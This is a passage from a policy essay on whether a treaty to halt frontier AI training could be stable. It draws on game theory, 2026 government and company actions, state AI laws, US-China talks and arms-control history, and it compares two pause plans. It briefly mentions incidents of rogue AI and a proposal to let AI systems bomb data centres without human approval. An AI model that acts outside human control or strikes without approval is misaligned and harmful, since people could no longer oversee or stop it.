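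A riskier race does not reliably produce restraint either. Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15, with *σ* at 0.1. Equal states can then sustain a mutual pause once the cost reaches about 0.6, but racing also remains stable until the cost reaches about 21. Racing stays stable because the model assumes that states gain speed by taking more risk. When a state doubles its risk, its chance of beating a rival that pauses rises to 95 percent.

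A more basic problem with applying this model to a training treaty is that even states that pause continue toward superintelligence. When both pause, one of them still reaches it, only more safely. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of getting there first, which a strict cap on training would eliminate.

The formula can be adapted to the case where pausing means stopping. A state that stops alone is then certain to lose, and it faces the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe from its rival as it would if it joined the race. If its rival is racing, joining is therefore always better, however bad the catastrophe would be. Both states can still have reason to keep to a mutual halt without outside enforcement. If the halt is worth 0.5 to each, a state that races alone does worse than that once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 2.3. But fear of catastrophe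 alone would never make either state stop while the other continued, unless a second racer adds to the danger, as in Gan's example.

### Whether governments are growing more afraid

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their first evidence is expert opinion. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

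The polls they cite can't show a trend, because each used a different question. In 2023, 43 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61 percent in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it posed risks to humanity. In 2025, 64 percent of Americans in another poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Opinion may not have changed since 2023, and these polls provide little evidence about the Chinese government.

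Governments' actions are better evidence. In late 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues present this as a progression from alarm to policy, but they leave out that President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. AI models were far more capable by then than when Biden signed the order, so in the country with the most advanced developers, restraint decreased as capability rose.

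The people building the technology seem to have become more worried in 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), a wave of incidents involving rogue AI prompted the statement. This account directly links dangerous capability to a demand for restraint.

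In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. Parekh summarizes the US and Chinese governments' response as "Washington and Beijing pass."

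Two months later, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, so he may well be more concerned than he was in 2025. But the model requires his concern to outweigh the value he places on winning, and his public position is that American leadership comes first.

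Xi's position is also hard to interpret, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader whether or not it fears losing control. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same known cost and leave differing beliefs to future work.

### Regulating the home market

The slower route doesn't require governments to agree about the danger. A regulatory equilibrium for AI, like the one Jain and Rao describe for satellites, would need rules that foreign developers must meet before they can sell. If accumulated capability produced such rules, danger should also have prompted them.

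| Rule | Main requirement | A condition of market access? | Did danger prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No, it relies on fines | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Only in a weak sense | Partly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Not directly | Possibly |
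| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Yes | Partly |
| China's draft export controls | Licences to export certain AI technologies | No, it restricts what leaves | Partly, alongside rivalry |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report in The Paypers, puts New York's revenue threshold at $500 million a year and its maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. They don't set a level of danger above which a model must stay off the market, and New York's $1 million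 fine is small for a company that trains frontier models.

Evidence of danger played some part in these laws. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned and which shaped SB 53, noted growing evidence that AI models could help novices with weapons. Illinois acted in July 2026, after the best models had become much better at hacking that spring, but its law builds on duties that California had adopted the year before. Concern about future capabilities explains the laws better than any harm AI had already done.

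The EU AI Act (2024) comes much closer to what the orbital argument requires. It applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply and require them to withdraw a model. The first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of the present ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A leap in capability did therefore change the law, although ChatGPT mostly showed that AI was useful and spreading fast.

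China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also apply to foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and let regulators block those that don't comply. The measures mainly regulate the content these services produce, so they are evidence that a large country can regulate market access, but not that catastrophic danger led it to do so.

The draft export controls that China published in October 2026 would not limit what Chinese companies train at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry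 said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could slow the spread of dangerous models, but they would also protect a national lead.

Even if every country copied the EU, market rules would do less for AI than for satellites. An operator has to put a satellite into orbit to serve its customers, so losing the customers removes the reason to launch. A developer can train a dangerous model without selling it to anyone, and a government can pay for one. In the corrected orbital model, national rules helped a treaty only by reducing how many satellites operators wanted. None of the AI rules in the table limits training. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and developers who cross it take on extra duties but are not prohibited from training.

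These rules could still make a treaty easier to run. Incident reports and audits give governments practice at inspecting developers, and a legal threshold forces developers to account for how much computation they use. Both help with verification, which a treaty needs whether or not dangerous capability already exists.

Governments can also act outside these laws. Parekh mentions that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The government can evidently act at short notice to stop an American company from selling a model, but the company still has the weights and the chips to train a successor.

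### What a company gave up

Anthropic went further than any of these laws require when it delayed a training run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the decision on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic acted because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than it could then meet, not because of an incident.

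Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors were free to carry on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a "step in the right direction, but not far enough".

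Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

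A six-week delay by one company hurts that company because its rivals keep going, and it probably does little for the world for the same reason. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. That competition may improve the companies' safety practices, but it limits any delay to what customers will tolerate.

Fear of AI doesn't by itself settle whether someone favours a pause, since Amodei and Lifland both regard AI as very dangerous but disagree about pausing. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI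 research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. The two disagree largely about how long safety research will take and whether China would reciprocate.

### When danger is also power

AI that can find software flaws or direct weapons is useful to governments as well as dangerous. Barnett and Scher expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, but not necessarily to restrain it. In one of their scenarios, an American national project races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over it. In another, countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This would be a form of restraint, but it depends on rivals being able to see and reach those projects, and Barnett and Scher worry that sabotage could escalate.

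The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a government may resist limits on a capability it values. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

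This is evidence against the idea that governments will give up AI capabilities as those capabilities become more dangerous, but it isn't conclusive, because the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a finished model. A government can object to a supplier setting limits and still accept the same limits in a treaty, where it would get something in return.

The same administration accepted a related limit two months later, when China did too. After meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", which may leave it allowed in smaller ones, and he didn't say how compliance would be checked. The agreement also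 covers how states use AI, so both countries can keep training more powerful models without breaching it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the American and Chinese governments have moved faster in 2026 than the dispute over global rules would suggest. In May, during Trump's visit to China, the two leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They met again in Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that this summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that the governments did set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls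 the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

Before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes reports that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

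The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a model got out of control. It is much less useful against cheating, because a state secretly training a prohibited model would be unlikely to report itself. Even for accidents, public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

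Competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test the improvement in relations. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A US official is therefore treating the danger of existing models as a reason to stay ahead rather than to accept the restraint a treaty needs.

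The exchange of testing methods has more potential to change this than anything else in the talks. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests and found the same dangers, each government would have more reason to believe that the other was also afraid, which is what a coordination game requires. But the two sides have so far discussed sharing methods. Sharing results would be harder, because results that show how dangerous a model is also show a rival what it can do.

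## What past treaties show about timing

Governments have limited other dangerous technologies, sometimes before anyone deployed them and sometimes after large arsenals existed. If treaties held only once a dangerous stockpile existed, we would expect the early bans to have failed. The table sorts eleven attempts by what existed when governments negotiated.

| Treaty | Timing | Stock, and who held it | What kept members in | Did it hold? |
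|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Before | No weapons on the continent | Little to gain there; members may inspect any station | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Before | Warheads in five states, none in orbit | Missiles on Earth did the job better | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Before | The same warheads, none on the seabed | Submarines did the job better | Yes |
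| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Before | Prototypes in a few states, including the US and China | Fear for their own soldiers; public disgust | Largely |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One side only | About nine American atomic bombs | Nothing, since it had no members | Never agreed |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | After | Battleships of five powers | Rivals could watch each other's shipyards | Until Japan gave notice in 1934 |
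| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | After | Nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in five states | Allies' protection, inspections, neighbours' restraint | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | After | A Soviet arsenal; the US was destroying its own | Little besides reputation | Membership yes, compliance no |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | After | Thousands of US and Soviet missiles, few defences against them | Fear of a costlier race; satellites | Until the US left in 2002 |
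| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | After | Ozone-destroying chemicals, mostly from rich countries | Trade restrictions, payments, substitutes | Yes |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | After | About 10,000 long-range warheads on each side | Inspections and satellites | Yes, but its last successor has expired |

### Bans on weapons that nobody had deployed

The bans covering Antarctica, orbit and the seabed are weaker evidence than they look. They kept existing kinds of weapon out of new places, and their members gave up little by staying out. A warhead in a silo or a submarine is easier to maintain and command than one in orbit. When the Soviet Union wanted something close to an orbital weapon, it deployed one, and from 1969 it had missiles that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. The United States chose not to call them a breach of the treaty. In 2024, American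 officials said Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied.

Existing nuclear arsenals may even have helped bring about the bans of 1967 and 1971. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first impetus for true nuclear arms control to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which shook the leaders on both sides. Fear of the weapons they already had may have made those leaders more willing to ban them from new places. That fear doesn't explain the Antarctic Treaty, though, which came three years before the crisis.

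Blinding lasers are a better test because some armed forces wanted them. By 1995, the US Army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production, and a Chinese company was offering another laser weapon for export. The United States at first resisted a ban but changed its position that autumn and cancelled its weapon. In October, governments adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid research or the use of lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and it has no inspectors. Nobody has documented large-scale use of blinding lasers in war since then.

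An army that used blinding lasers first would have gained a brief advantage, but many of its own soldiers might then have been blinded. Governments could foresee this before it happened. The protocol banning the lasers is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that bans hold only after a stock of the weapon exists. But governments were giving up a minor weapon and had plenty of alternatives, so the protocol is much weaker evidence about a technology as valuable as frontier AI.

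### One state's bomb, then five states' bombs

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls and penalties were working. No state could have vetoed a penalty. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, with controls to follow. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

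Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but only the United States had any, so it and the Soviet Union had opposite interests. The United States wouldn't give up its bombs in return for a promise. The Soviet Union wouldn't stop its own work because the United States still had bombs and would know how to make more even after destroying them. A state that is behind in AI could object to a training cap on the same grounds.

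By 1968, five states had nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their arsenals, obliged them to negotiate on disarmament, and barred all other members from having nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Finke notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and that North Korea, which left in 2003, is the only member to have used the treaty's exit clause.

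The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was made after nuclear weapons already existed, but most of the states it has restrained had none of their own, so for most members it works as an early ban. States that already had nuclear weapons kept building them, and the world total rose to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. Only South Africa has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so before joining the treaty.

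Other countries' arsenals did help in one respect. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If two states lead in AI, they might likewise cooperate to keep others from catching up. But a training treaty would also have to restrain the leaders, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't an encouraging precedent for that.

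### A breach that began before the signing

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty with on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed this provision from the final text, which governments signed in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

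The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*, employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. Leitenberg reports that seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, but Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

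The Biological Weapons Convention is about as clear a test as history offers of a treaty made after a dangerous capability exists. When talks began, the Soviet Union had biological weapons and the United States had only just decided to give up its own. The existence of these weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two most important members, from cheating on a huge scale. Nobody has fully explained why it cheated. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes historians of the programme who could not establish its purpose or its intended targets. One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too, because a US double agent had fed them a false story. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the story didn't affect the decision.

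Finke counts 189 parties to the convention, and no member has ever formally left. By membership alone it would be among the most successful treaties in the table, but the Soviet programme had been expanding for almost 18 years before the laboratory director defected. That is far longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's main example. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs so much power and so many chips, but the Soviet Union also hid whole factories.

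### How trade restrictions changed the ozone game

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Of all the stocks in the table, atmospheric CFCs are the most like debris because they last for decades, harm every country and are of no use to anyone once released.

Visible damage did help the negotiations. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) notes that the 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica mobilised public opinion and led industry to begin accepting that controls were coming. But the United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols seven years earlier, and scientists hadn't yet proved what caused the hole when governments signed the protocol.

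Countries that feared skin cancer were still tempted to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol, because a country outside the treaty would benefit from a healthier ozone layer and could keep making cheap CFCs. The treaty therefore barred its members from trading with non-members in CFCs, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

Suppose each of 20 countries loses 10 points by phasing out CFCs, and each country's phase-out gives the other 19 countries 1 point each. If all 20 take part, each comes out 9 points ahead. But a country that drops out avoids the 10-point loss and still benefits from the others' efforts. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each country does better by dropping out whatever the others do.

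Now suppose members and outsiders can't trade with each other, and a country loses 1 point for each trading partner it gives up. If every country is in the treaty, one that left would still save 10 points but would lose 19 in trade, so it stays. A country that joined alone would lose 10 points by joining and another 19 in trade, so it waits. Full membership and no membership are both stable, which makes this a coordination game. Once 15 of the other 19 countries are members, a country does better by joining, so the tipping point is 15. If members make up 6 of the 10 points that a newcomer loses by joining, the tipping point falls to 12.

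Real countries behaved much like this. About two dozen joined the Montreal Protocol at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Each new member then shrank the market left to outsiders, which the OECD calls an "accelerator factor". South Korea already made half the CFCs it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened to ban products made with CFCs even if they contained none. Korea joined in 1992. A year later, members dropped the threat against products that contained no CFCs because detecting them would have cost too much.

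India and China said they would join the Montreal Protocol only if they received enough money. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund for poorer countries, initially with $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Almost every other country then had good reason to join. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009.

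Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that members' threat to stop trading was credible because the restrictions also protected members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to carry out the threat.

The tipping point depends on trade, costs and payments, not on the quantity of CFCs already in the air. The same rules could therefore have worked before the ozone hole appeared if enough countries had been willing to start. The buildup of CFCs helped to create that willingness, but it didn't keep countries in the treaty.

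Ozone was an unusually favourable case, however. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to reasonable substitutes, a strong scientific consensus, and benefits large enough that some influential states had reason to act alone. DuPont, the biggest American producer of CFCs, expected to profit from replacements. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that the same companies could sell. But substitutes for CFCs also looked scarce before the treaty. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that companies disclosed almost no alternatives before the signing and found far more than they had expected afterwards.

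### What inspectors give away

If verification would have exposed the Soviet biological programme, why don't states simply insist on it? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that inspections strict enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to defeat the state that allows them. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Without discounting, the first state complies if:

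[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal that a cheater would forfeit, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Let *S* be 20, *k* be 2 and *λ* be 10 percent. Monitoring then has to detect at least a third of attempts in each period if success is worth 100, but only about 6 percent if it is worth 50. An existing stock can help by making success worth less. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons change the balance of power less than the first few do.

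This is the best argument for waiting in the history of arms control, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, a state that has accumulated weapons has usually accumulated skill too, which makes secret work more likely to succeed. If *λ* doubles to 20 percent in the second case, monitoring has to detect 25 percent of attempts instead of 6 percent. Second, the argument assumes that each addition to the stock matters less than the one before. Like Diekert's similar assumption, this may not hold for AI.

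Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it may also give the inspecting state a reason to attack or arm. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how weak it was.

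States have mostly limited what they could count from outside. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, though the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then, which may be part of the reason.

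Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a prohibited model or serving customers. Inspecting the data centre from inside could expose a company's methods or model weights, along with any military work on the same machines. Negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated medium-range missiles, solved a similar problem. Inspectors at a Soviet missile plant used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. This method did not depend on either side building more missiles first.

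### Few cases and a biased sample

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effect of an existing stock of weapons from the other differences between them, and governments choose which treaties to sign. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. If it is right, the early bans lasted because hardly anyone wanted the weapons, and governments would have refused to ban weapons they valued more.

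Battleships are a partial exception. They were central to naval power in 1922, and the treaties reduced spending on them for over a decade, although the same governments kept arming in other ways. The ABM Treaty also restricted weapons that both sides valued. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration used that treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage together. A government may accept a limit on something important if the limit also serves its other goals.

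Nuclear arms treaties have ended even when both sides had large arsenals. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that American and Soviet agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. But the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states, and Finke notes that New START, the last successor to START, has expired. The United States and Russia each still had thousands of warheads both times.

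The record therefore doesn't support the claim that treaties hold only once the dangerous capability exists. Some bans have held without a deployed stock of what they banned, while the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons treaty failed in different ways even though such stocks existed. An existing stock may still make agreement somewhat easier, since the missile crisis of 1962 and the ozone hole of 1985 both made governments more willing to negotiate. In each case, though, the stock had been growing for many years before a sudden scare made governments act.

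## Treaty terms that could work without waiting

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions kept countries in the treaty by making it expensive to stay out. If an AI treaty could include equally effective terms, governments wouldn't need to let AI become more dangerous for the treaty to hold. Of the two most detailed plans for restraining AI, one would halt frontier training as soon as governments are willing, and the other would first let AI overtake top human experts.

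### Stopping early

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 takes the first approach. Its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP covers new models. People could keep using older ones, but any further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main cap by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from running those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications because these take a lot of chips.

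Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach the cap. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The United States and China, which would jointly run the agreement, could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no member could stockpile them for a breakout.

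The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, in under six years a training run at the cap would be as effective as a run 500 times larger is today. Grok 4's training run was about that larger size.

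Checking compliance with a research ban is much harder than inspecting a building full of chips. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes monitoring easier. But the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in secret with at least five times as many people.

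Scher and colleagues oppose waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when a new model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control both how people run it and how developers train its successors, which requires more intrusive inspections. Waiting also gives governments time to build secret data centres.

Such inspections may already be needed for existing models. Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of August 2025 would do little to advance superintelligence, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests that newer models are speeding up AI research considerably. By the draft's reasoning, governments that adopted it now would also have to restrict some uses of existing models.

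The draft includes a six-stage path for governments that aren't ready to sign all of it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would warn each other before major training runs, then test ways of inspecting chips. The incident channel they set up in 2026 would fit among these early steps, which require little sacrifice and don't depend on either government being very afraid. However, the cap doesn't take effect until the fourth stage, so capability would keep growing until then.

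### Stopping later

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a scenario that sets out Plan A, the group's recommendation for governments. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Plan A also begins with a halt. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training while they negotiated. Training would then resume under a rule that frontier companies must publish their algorithms but keep their best models' weights secure. Capability would rise until about 2035, when the countries would pause again. By then, AI would outperform top human experts.

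*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the reasons for this. A pause is useful mainly for the safety research done during it, and capable AI could do much of that research. Without that help, the work might take the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of years at human speed. Research on weak models may also be irrelevant to strong ones. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have had to discard most of their safety work. A badly run early pause could also use up the political will for a better one.

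The same author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future under a well-executed Plan A, 50 percent under ten years of simple compute caps and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal judgements. The comparison is also tilted towards Plan A, because the simple caps make no exceptions for safety research, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, is less optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and that its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

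Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to do the safety research, because an early system may not be able to solve the hardest problems and one that could solve them may already be dangerous. They also want a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project replies that a complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. It concedes that such a halt is the better choice for anyone who expects the deal to be stable and doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety.

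Plan A lets capability grow because it expects the resulting AI to be useful. It doesn't argue that greater danger would keep governments in the treaty.

The plans also differ in what happens when governments disagree. The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues stays where it is unless both the United States and China agree to raise it. Under Plan A, governments that see a dangerous training method have to bargain for a ban, so a deadlock could let the method continue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the outcome of that bargaining would depend on what most nations thought unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

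### Threatening to destroy the chips

Plan A would let the world's stock of chips grow enormously. To stop a member from using them in a breakout, it would put new American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would each move to seize the other's chips, and each owner would destroy its own first. Both would then be left with smaller reserves, in proportion to the chips they had before the deal.

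Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. By 2040, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. The reserves would be split 80 to 8 in the United States' favor. If the United States cheated and China responded by triggering the destruction, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. China would also have wrecked much of its own economy, because the plan exposes chip factories and robots to destruction too.

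Barrett's three-stage game leaves out threats like this one, which members wouldn't want to carry out. China would destroy the chips only if it feared a runaway advance in AI more than falling behind. Forethought suggests that as the stock of compute grows, governments could program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat believable, much like Barrett's Doomsday Machine, but a false alarm could be ruinous.

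Limiting the number of chips from the start would leave far fewer to destroy. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits such a limit but doesn't require it, and it also keeps military strikes as a last resort. A threat to bomb a data centre is probably more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power.

### What the first defector gains

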